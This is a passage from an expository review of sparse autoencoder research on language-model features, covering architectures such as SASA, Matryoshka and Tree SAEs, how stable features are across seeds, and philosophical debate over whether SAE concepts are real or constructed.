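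The proposed replacement, SASA, groups latents and applies sparsity to the groups. In the GPT-2 version, each of 4,096 groups has six decoder directions. The encoder computes six numbers per group and keeps the 20 groups with the longest vectors active. Because the sparsity limit counts groups, an active group can use several directions without using up more of the limit. A group can therefore learn the plane that contains a circle and represent a position on the circle by its coordinates in that plane. A further penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within each group.

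Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this objective is lowest when one group handles the whole feature and spans exactly its subspace. They assume that the data contain a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, that one group fires at a time, that this group is at least as wide as the feature, and that the extra penalty is small. They don't prove that training reaches this solution, or that the result holds when several features are present together.

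The GPT-2 experiments compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same number of decoder directions and active coordinates:

| Measure | SASA | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, full | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in ten concept families, mean | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language-modelling performance retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |
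| Score of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families included weekdays, colours and animals. The comparison of family absorption somewhat favours SASA because it counts a whole SASA group as one unit but scores other SAEs by single latents. Identifying the family member, such as which weekday a text mentions, is a fairer test because every SAE could use up to six decoder directions. SASA's description score is lower because it puts several related values into one unit.

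In a synthetic test in the same paper, a TopK SAE spread a 16-dimensional feature over about 32 latents when L0 was 64, but over about 647 when L0 was 32. A four-dimensional feature took about eight latents in both cases. The counts of 32 and eight match the two latents per dimension that Michaud and colleagues found. An L0 too low for the most complex features may therefore cause more splitting than curvature does.

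### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs address splitting and absorption by changing the reconstruction objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as follows:

1. Put 65,536 latents in a fixed order and choose five cut-offs: the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536.
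2. Run the encoder once and apply BatchTopK to the result.
3. Rebuild the activation vector five times, using only the latents up to each cut-off.
4. Add the five squared errors and train on the total, along with a small term that revives dead latents.

If M is the set of cut-offs and x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

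Suppose the latent for words starting with S is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes after the first 30,720. Suppose also that both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. If the S latent fires on "short", each of the four narrower reconstructions lacks only the "short" direction and has a squared error of 1, compared with 2 if the S latent stays off and both directions are missing. Absorption, in which the S latent stays off, would therefore use one fewer active latent but add 1 to the error of each narrower reconstruction, or 4 to the loss.

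This protection works only if the two latents are in different bands of the ordering. If both are among the first 2,048, every reconstruction includes both, and the nested loss doesn't discourage absorption any more than an ordinary loss does. The narrowest dictionary is also the most prone to feature hedging.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average instead of three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words fired on "Lily" when the SAE had 300 latents, but not when it had 1,000. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside one for Lily.

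The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in Gemma's activations than BatchTopK did (70% against 72%), and it took about 50% longer to train. Its advantage may also not hold for every model and L0. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, with 120 active latents, BatchTopK had less full first-letter absorption than the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE was still the best of the three standard types on concept families.

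### Building in a tree

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which specific latent belongs under which general one. Researchers have usually inferred this from activation coverage, treating latent A as the parent of latent B if A fires almost every time B does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go wrong. One latent in the paper fires mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but it also fires weakly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those words counts as its child under the coverage rule.

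A Tree SAE arranges its latents in layers and assigns each one a parent in a lower layer or no parent. It sets a child's activation to zero whenever the parent is off. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each successive layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. This pushes a child to refine what its parent already supplies. Training periodically moves dead children to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

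On GPT-2 Small, with 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than TopK. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations more accurately than either of the other two. The comparison also included another hierarchical design, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). It selects latents by matching pursuit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks the direction that best fits what remains of the activation. This design had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than TopK.

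Tree SAEs had the largest lead on a new measure of hierarchy. For each parent and child latent, Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect when the child fires, then checked whether the parent's and child's directions were both among the five latent directions closest to the probe's. This filters out pairs like time and political parties. But the probe's labels come from the SAE's child latent, so the measure tests whether the SAE's hierarchy is coherent, not whether the language model uses it.

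The fixed tree also has drawbacks. Many latents died, and some pairs still failed the test. Each latent can have only one parent, although a latent for Einstein might belong under both physicists and Germans. If a parent wrongly stays off, all its descendants have to stay off as well.

### Whether a better architecture removes the dependence

Bussmann and colleagues regard the problems of wide SAEs as "artifacts of myopic training objectives" that simple changes can overcome. Their absorption results support this for at least one problem. Hindupur and colleagues doubt that any single architecture will suit every model and concept, and the remedies so far fit that view better. Each one reduces a particular distortion by adding an assumption, and usually a new setting:

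| Architecture | Added assumption | New choice for the researcher | Known drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaDE | Distance separates concepts | How sharply latents compete | Can produce overly specialised latents |
| SASA | A feature fits in one small subspace | Directions per group | Lower description scores |
| Matryoshka | General latents can rebuild much of the activation alone | Number and size of nested dictionaries | Slightly worse reconstruction, longer training |
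| Tree SAE | Each latent has at most one parent | Number and size of layers | Many dead latents |

The new settings affect the results. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the size of SASA's groups from six directions to two, mean absorption in concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, nearly the level of the Matryoshka SAE. The penalty meant to fit each group to its feature only partly did so. In synthetic data, groups matched to one-dimensional features still used about 4.2 dimensions. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within it, so a researcher could count one concept or four depending on whether they count groups or regions.

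*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear across sparsity levels or training runs.

A better architecture can still be worth having if independent evidence supports its assumption. Low absorption alone is weak evidence, because an SAE can score well by keeping a general latent for a category the researcher chose, whether or not the model uses that category. The evidence for "short" was stronger because ablation showed that the model relied on the S direction. Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with Wednesday and Thursday supports the circle in a similar way.

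Dalili and Mahdavi also tested some of SASA's groups on Mistral-7B. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name as the next word from 86% to 41%, while removing random or unrelated subspaces barely changed it. Weekdays gave a similar result. This is good evidence that the model uses those two subspaces, but it doesn't show that the Mistral version's group size of eight directions is right for the model's other concepts.

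## Same settings, different random start

Two researchers can use the same architecture, width and L0, train on the same activations in the same order, and still get different latents because their random seeds differ. The loss has many local minima, meaning sets of weights that no small change improves, and different seeds can lead to different ones.

### How many latents recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

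The latents in an SAE have no natural order, so latent 12 in one needn't correspond to latent 12 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which matches latents one-to-one so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder rows and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

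Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast. Latents that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't show that a latent would appear again with a different random start.

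According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs may therefore overstate how similar independently trained ones would be.

### A higher score for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers can achieve much more consistency and should report it routinely. Their score also pairs latents one to one, but it averages the similarities instead of applying a cut-off:

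$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here a_i and b_j are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, n is their width, and π is a one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-160m, scored about 0.80.

An average of 0.80 is compatible with a much lower share of matched latents. If half the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and half 0.65, the average is 0.80, but only 50% exceed 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose each architecture's settings to maximise the score, so 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both an average and two shares, which makes differences between them easier to see.

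Pairs with a higher average seem to be closer in meaning. A language model rated how alike the descriptions of paired latents were, and pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Frequently active latents were also more consistent, with mean similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

Song and colleagues also tested their score on synthetic data with known features. The data had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE of the right width and k matched the true features with a score of 0.97, while an SAE with an L1 penalty reached 0.63. In both cases, agreement between runs ended up close to agreement with the true features.

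When a TopK SAE had 160 latents for 80 features, it scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 between runs. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to spare capacity, which lets several latents match the same feature well. The scoring also contributes, because the comparison with the true features uses only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160. If the best 80 agreed at 0.95 and the rest at 0.59, the average would be 0.77. Runs can therefore agree poorly overall even when each contains a good set of latents among many redundant ones.

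### Which settings raise consistency

On Pythia-160m, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest scores of the seven architectures that Song and colleagues compared. Paulo and Belrose had found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK, and a larger study agrees with them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. Their comparison of architectures includes these results:

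| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 SAE was more stable than a TopK SAE with a similar L0, but it reconstructed the activations less well. It was also more stable than a TopK SAE with about the same reconstruction quality, but to match that quality it needed nearly three times as many active latents (91 versus 32).

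The results may conflict because the L1 SAEs in Song and colleagues' study had many rarely active latents, which lowered the average. The studies also used different models and training recipes, so it is too early to call either architecture more consistent in general.

The evidence on k is clearer. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs became less consistent as k increased, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with three seeds on Pythia-70m. About 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents were dead, but even among those that fired, only about 16% were stable.

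When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### A stable plane with unstable latents

A latent can fail to recur even when both SAEs have found the same structure. Suppose two runs cover the same circular feature with eight latents each. In the first run the latents point at 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on, and in the second at 22.5, 67.5, 112.5 degrees and so on. If the feature's values are spread evenly, both arrangements have the same average loss.

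Each latent's nearest counterpart in the other run is 22.5 degrees away, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.92. The two runs therefore share no latents at a cut-off of 0.95, but all eight at the usual cut-off of 0.7. Both sets of latents span the same plane, so comparing the planes would show perfect agreement.

If the second run's rotation were random, all eight latents would match at a cut-off of 0.95 in about 81% of runs, and none would match in the rest. That cut-off allows an angle of up to 18.2 degrees, and the nearest counterpart is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 22.5 degrees away. A researcher with only two runs could conclude that the latents were perfectly stable or completely unstable.

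Gerasimov and colleagues looked for something similar in GPT-2 by estimating how many dimensions a set of decoder directions effectively uses. Stable latents used about 80% of the 768 available dimensions, while the same number of unstable ones used 59% to 65%. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also described the unstable latents in other SAEs well.

This is evidence of shared structure, but 59% to 65% of 768 is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction. The finding is better evidence that the unstable latents share a broad region than that they lie in many small, cleanly separated subspaces like the circle's plane.

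The team also built synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The latents for ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, while those for the features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. The plane itself was more similar across runs than expected by chance. But rotation within the plane can't alone explain such a low rate, because latents spread evenly around it would usually include one within 45 degrees of any given direction, which is close enough to pass the 0.7 test. Some of the latents for the plane's features had probably picked up parts of other features or gone largely unused.

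Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a case where an explanation might hold for a group of latents but not for each one.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 also mattered less individually. Switching off a set of stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Descriptions of unstable latents tended to be about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while descriptions of stable latents were more often about phrases such as "no longer".

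Pooling several runs can produce a more stable SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues built one from the latents that recurred most often across runs, then trained it briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, though some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions. Those directions therefore seem to help reconstruction, even if no single one is essential.

### Why crowded latents recur

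Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a latent's stability from a single run. The best of their six statistics was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 81.6% of the time, compared with 61.0% for activation frequency and 86.9% for all six statistics combined.

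They had expected the opposite. An isolated direction should turn up in every run, while a crowded region leaves more ways to arrange the latents, as on the circle. Crowded regions may represent important concepts that get many latents in every run. Or a crowded region may contain so many directions that one of them passes the 0.7 test by luck.

To test the second explanation, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fired. A stable latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its best match and at most 0.03 with those of its second-best match. On the circle, by contrast, if one latent fired on each input, each would cover a 45-degree arc and share half of it with each of two latents in the other run, so neither would be the clear match. Most of the stable latents therefore seem to have real counterparts.

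This doesn't contradict the account of shared subspaces, because Lim and colleagues tested stable latents, while Gerasimov and colleagues were explaining unstable ones. A latent can also lie in a subspace of several hundred dimensions without close neighbours.

Crowding doesn't necessarily mean the latents are good, because splitting and too low an L0 also make decoder directions more alike. Some of the latents that recur most reliably could therefore be fragments or mixtures.

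### What recurrence proves

A latent that appears in nearly all of 96 SAEs is not an accident of the starting weights, but it could still depend on the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept that order the same across seeds, which Lim and colleagues note probably makes latents easier to match.

Whether latents recur also depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' latents could still score highly, so a stability test can reveal a problem that description scores don't.

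But comparing runs can't reveal an error they all make. Absorption lowered the loss in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, and a new seed doesn't change that. If two runs reached exactly the absorbed solution, they would score 1.00 against each other but only 0.93 against the four true features, because the child's latent has a similarity of 0.71 with its feature. Even the lower score wouldn't show that the parent's latent doesn't fire when the child is present, because it leaves out the encoder.

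The synthetic test of agreement between runs couldn't have exposed this weakness, because Song and colleagues chose the active features at random, so no feature was nested inside another. Their results show that agreement tracks how well the SAE recovers the true features when those features are independent and the SAE has the right width and k.

Some settings may make latents recur more often across seeds while making them less accurate. Paulo and Belrose found that a lower k and longer training made their SAEs more consistent. Earlier benchmark results associated both changes with more absorption, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. A researcher who chose k for consistency alone could set it below the L0 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found mixed latents.

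*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that consistency and absorption can change separately. It compares BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. The share of matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. Absorption didn't systematically fall as the data increased, and SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference.

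## Whether dependence on settings shows that concepts are constructed

Width, sparsity, architecture and random seed all change which latents an SAE has. Someone might conclude that the concepts were never in the language model, and that researchers produce them by choosing the settings. The argument has three premises:

1. The list of latents varies with the settings.
2. Nothing in the model's activations singles out one setting as correct.
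3. If the researcher's choice fixes a list, and nothing in the model favours that choice, the list is constructed rather than discovered.

Premise 1 is true of only part of each list. In one group of TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 62% of latents recurred in nearly every run. An argument from variation doesn't apply to latents that stay the same, though it does apply to any claim that one particular list is complete.

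Premise 2 is too strong. The loss can't determine its own sparsity penalty, because the researcher sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. But other facts about the activations can rule out settings, as the sharp rise in decoder similarity does for a very low L0. The premise also leaves out the later layers, which turn the activations into a prediction, and ablation gives some evidence of which directions those layers depend on. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the premise, in which some settings are ruled out and a range of others remains open.

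Premise 3 confuses choosing a question with choosing its answer. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defines the centre of population of the United States as the crossing point of two lines, one with equal numbers of people to its north and south and the other with equal numbers to its east and west. Dennett made up the details, including the rule that a person's location is that of their navel. But he didn't choose where the point is, and he was confident that it had moved west over the previous ten years. He also defines a point from the locations of all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as precise but useless. So a description can depend on someone's choices and still state facts that nobody chose, though that doesn't make it useful.

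Whether a list of latents is like this depends on how it changes with the settings.

### Resolution, distortion and arbitrariness

Some changes of setting are changes of resolution, and both lists can then be true. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) gives the example of sea level. Over the whole globe, the sea's surface follows an ellipsoid about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. At a finer scale, the sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. At a still finer scale, sea level differs by about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal, which oceanographers attribute to local factors such as currents and wind. The local patterns are more complicated than the ellipsoid and leave smaller errors, but none of these patterns makes the others false.

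Other changes are distortions, where a latent is wrong by some standard outside the SAE. For example, the latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", even though the model was using the S direction to spell the word. Calling this an error assumes there is a fact, independent of the SAE, that the latent failed to match. Evidence of distortion is therefore evidence against the view that SAE concepts are merely constructed.

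The remaining possibility is that equally good lists of latents divide the same space differently, so the choice between them is arbitrary. For example, eight latents evenly spaced around a circle would describe it equally well if they were all rotated by 22.5 degrees. If someone named the latents, the random initialization would determine the boundaries between the names.

| What happened | Kind of dependence | Evidence |
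|---|---|---|
| One base64 latent became three in a wider SAE | Resolution | The three together covered the same tokens |
| "Make sure" gained a latent in a wider SAE | Resolution, with a gap in the narrower list | Error fell where the new latent fired |
| The S latent stayed silent on "short" | Distortion | A probe and ablation |
| Latents became mixtures at a low L0 | Distortion | Known features in synthetic data |
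| Latents turned within a plane | Arbitrariness | Equal loss in the idealised circle |
| Some GPT-2 latents recurred in almost no other run | Uncertain | Partly shared subspaces |

A compound latent can be accurate or distorting, depending on what the researcher claims it describes. "Blue square" may accurately describe the inputs on which a latent fires, at a finer resolution than "blue". But if the model handles colour and shape separately, treating that latent as a unit of the model's computation distorts how the model works.

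Only arbitrariness directly supports the conclusion that concepts are constructed, and it does so only for the latents and their boundaries, since every rotation describes the same circle in the same plane.

### Rotation in factor analysis

Psychologists ran into the same problem in the first half of the twentieth century. Factor analysis explains the correlations between test scores by a few underlying factors. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder:

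$$x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon$$

Here x is the list of a person's scores, f holds their factor values, Λ holds the weights and ε is the remainder. For any rotation R,

$$\Lambda f = (\Lambda R)(R^{\top} f)$$

If the original factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the rotated factors also are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The new weights and factors therefore fit the correlations exactly as well as the old ones.

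Suppose a psychologist gives two verbal tests and two mathematical ones. The weights could be either of these:

| Tests | General ability | Verbal over mathematical | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both verbal tests | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Both mathematical tests | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The first pair of factors describes a general ability and a tendency to do better on one kind of test. The second pair, the first rotated by 45 degrees, describes two separate abilities. Both pairs predict a correlation of 0.58 between tests of the same kind and 0.40 between tests of different kinds. Charles Spearman argued for a general factor of intelligence and Louis Thurstone for several primary abilities, and correlations like these can't show which of them was right.

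Thurstone's solution was to prefer "simple structure", in which each test has large weights on few factors and small weights on the rest. This favours the second pair. The rule is much like a preference for sparsity and has the same weakness. It will find separate abilities if people have them, but it also returns a tidy answer if they don't.

The precedent doesn't make every set of SAE latents arbitrary, because correlations contain much less information than the activation vectors themselves. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and never occur together. The vectors then form an L shape with one arm for each feature. Axes along the arms describe every vector with one number, while axes turned by 45 degrees need two, so the first pair fits the data better. If the vectors spread evenly around a circle, no pair of axes is better than another. Rotation is therefore a good model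 for latents that cover a curved feature evenly, but not for latents that match separate, sparse features.

### One true list

The most ambitious realist position is that SAEs with good enough settings converge on the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about an idealised set of features is an early version. Three findings together make the best case for this position: SAEs recover the true features in some synthetic data, many latents recur across seeds and widths, and ablating some of them changes the model's output in ways that match their labels. The last finding would be especially surprising if the units were artefacts of the SAE, because SAE training never uses the model's output.

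In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) argues that this evidence supports much less than the ambitious claim. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in his own name, separates the weak claim that networks represent many things as directions, which has good evidence behind it, from the strong claim that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions. Researchers often add that each direction has a single meaning people can understand, which Smith also doubts.

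One of Smith's objections is that it's unclear which concepts are simple. "Dog" might be simple or a compound of breeds, and "greyhound" might be simpler than "dog". If the world has no natural division into simple concepts, there may be no unique list for an SAE to converge on. Increasing the width wouldn't help, since an SAE of unlimited width could learn one direction for each data point. Gao and colleagues had also described this limit as uninteresting. Smith compares it to a Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and so misses the point of having a number system.

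Another objection is that a unit may be real without having a meaning anyone could read from the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input. Smith also found latents in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in a grammatical task, but the examples from a large corpus that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. He concludes that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may differ between tasks.

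His most far-reaching objection, adapted from Dennett, is that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero might prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave it a better expected result. The program must at some point represent its decision, but its reasons may not exist anywhere except in the search as a whole. A language model might likewise recall a fact or pursue a goal without having a direction for it, in which case even a perfect SAE would miss that fact or goal.

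These objections count against a unique and complete list, but they don't show that researchers invented the latent for Arabic script. Some of the evidence has also changed since 2024. In a discussion below the essay, Smith wrote that the strong hypothesis seemed to predict some visible change once an SAE reached the right settings, and that he knew of no evidence of such a change even in toy models. Bereska and colleagues have since reported a plateau in the number of features on parity tasks, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a minimum in decoder similarity at the true L0 of their synthetic data. Both results support the realist view, but only for simple systems. In a later review of his essay, Smith says that he should have been more confident and that belief in the strong hypothesis has become much less common.

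Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, questions whether latents could be the parts that make up word meanings. On that view, "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod points out that latents aren't parts of a meaning just because an SAE can rebuild activation vectors from them. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be interchangeable, and a small set of them could rebuild many words. But the columns have no meaning, and words share them because of fonts and page layout.

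He then looks at what latents describe. Four latents in Bricken and colleagues' SAE are clearly active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. One is for forms of "grow", and the others are for words ending in "-ing", for words that predict "me" or "myself", and for verbs involving the body. The first covers most of the word's meaning, so the others hardly look like components of that meaning. A random sample of 25 Gemma Scope latents included one for salt, one for air conditioning and one for video compression standards. These are far too specific to be a basic vocabulary from which other meanings could be made.

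Grindrod prefers a form of holism, in which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. He treats latents as further members of that network, on the same level as words. This suggests comparing settings by which latents are near each other, even if the individual latents change. Leask and colleagues mention some support for this approach. When Bricken and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of decoder directions from SAEs of different widths, latents for related concepts lay near each other. But this is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional map can distort distances in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

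Grindrod recognises a difficulty with his proposal. A network needs separate nodes, but there is always another direction between any two. He replies that nobody expects a meaningful concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for his example but less so for days or temperatures, where Bhalla and colleagues found activations lying along continuous shapes. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as "tall", may be continuous. He also declines to rely on Leask and colleagues' finding that SAEs have no canonical units, because he says it rests on just two SAEs, but they studied eight for GPT-2 and two from Gemma Scope.

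### Several true lists

Dennett's view of patterns allows more than one correct list. In his example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture is a row of black bars with some dots flipped at random, a sender can instead state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Even with a quarter of the dots flipped, an efficient code uses only about 730 bits for the exceptions, plus a few for the rule. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

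He then imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated and makes fewer errors. Brown might claim that his pattern is the real one, but Jones can answer that he makes just as much money with less work.

Choosing a width involves a similar trade-off. Naming one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, while naming one out of about a million takes 20. With 50 active latents, a simple code would use 700 bits per token for the narrow SAE and 1,000 for the wide one, not counting the bits needed to record how strongly each latent fires. The wide SAE has to reduce the error enough to justify the extra 300 bits. The reduction required depends on how much errors matter for the purpose at hand, which can't be determined from the activations.

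The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the differences between accounts look too small. In his view, two accounts might lead to different predictions about what someone will do, and each might sometimes be right where the other is wrong. There might still be no deeper fact about which one describes the person's real beliefs. Latents rotated around a circle are like the temperature scales, because a simple formula converts a position in one set of axes into a position in the other. SAEs of different widths are more like the accounts Dennett describes, because each misses things that the other may include.

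In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defends a similar pluralism about natural kinds. Botanists long placed garlic and onions in the lily family, but florists don't call them lilies. Dupré argues that both classifications follow real similarities and that neither has to replace the other. By this reasoning, one latent for the letter L and two latents for its capital and lower-case forms could both be correct.

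The main worry about this pluralism is that it may accept too much. McAllister points out that any dataset is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. An SAE divides an activation vector into a reconstruction and an error, but a dictionary of random directions would do so too. Dennett needs to distinguish patterns that reflect structures in the world from patterns that don't. McAllister argues that Dennett's criteria, economy and success on new data, fail to do this, and that if any pattern is real then all of them are.

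Interventions help with this in a language model. For example, removing Dalili and Mahdavi's month subspace made Mistral-7B much less likely to predict a month name, while removing random subspaces had little effect. McAllister could reply that the results of interventions are further data, which also contain endless patterns. That would be a fair objection to using interventions as a general test for what is real, but a researcher choosing between two dictionaries doesn't need such a test. If only one dictionary predicts the effects of new interventions, that is a good reason to prefer it.

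### Perspectives, agreements and uses

Perspectivists hold that scientific claims are always made from some point of view. Ronald Giere's *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) starts from colour vision. People with three types of colour receptor can distinguish surfaces that people with two types can't. Both groups respond to real differences in light, and neither sees colours as they are independently of any visual system. Giere extends this to scientific instruments, each of which responds to only some aspects of what it is used to observe.

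It is therefore sensible to report which SAE a latent came from. Hu and colleagues make a related point about interpretability as a whole, arguing that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how someone measured it, and that the unit of explanation is a hypothesis to test. For example, when researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, the result can depend on how they altered the input and how they scored the output.

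A claim stops being perspectival once it includes the settings, which is a difficulty for perspectivism. If a JumpReLU SAE with 16,000 latents has one that fires on Arabic script, that is true from everyone's perspective. But it is a fact about the SAE, and the original question about the language model is still open. Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) offers an answer by treating phenomena as stable events that people can infer from different kinds of data within different perspectives. On this view, latents could count as evidence about the model when other methods lead to the same conclusion.

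Social constructivists give more weight to how researchers reach agreement. For *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a laboratory working on a hormone called TRF. They describe how statements about TRF lost their qualifications until people treated them as facts, and they argue that TRF's reality resulted from this process and so can't explain it. Andrew Pickering's *Constructing Quarks* (1984) describes how physicists in the 1960s attributed certain particle tracks to stray neutrons. In the 1970s, new theories gave physicists a reason to look for a new kind of interaction, and they adopted methods of interpretation that made such tracks evidence for it.

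One could give a similar account of SAE research. Leask and colleagues chose their similarity cut-offs after looking at the data, and used different ones for GPT-2 and Gemma. Language models write most of the feature labels. Many groups study the same public SAEs, so a division produced by one training run could become a familiar "feature" through repeated use.

But agreement doesn't explain results that researchers hadn't wanted. In their first test on real SAEs, Zhang and colleagues predicted a negative correlation but found a positive one. Their choices explain why they calculated that correlation, but not why it came out positive. A constructivist would point out that they then developed a new measure, with a different version for each layer, and this is a good reason for caution. Still, they tested the new measure on new families of nouns, where it could also have failed.

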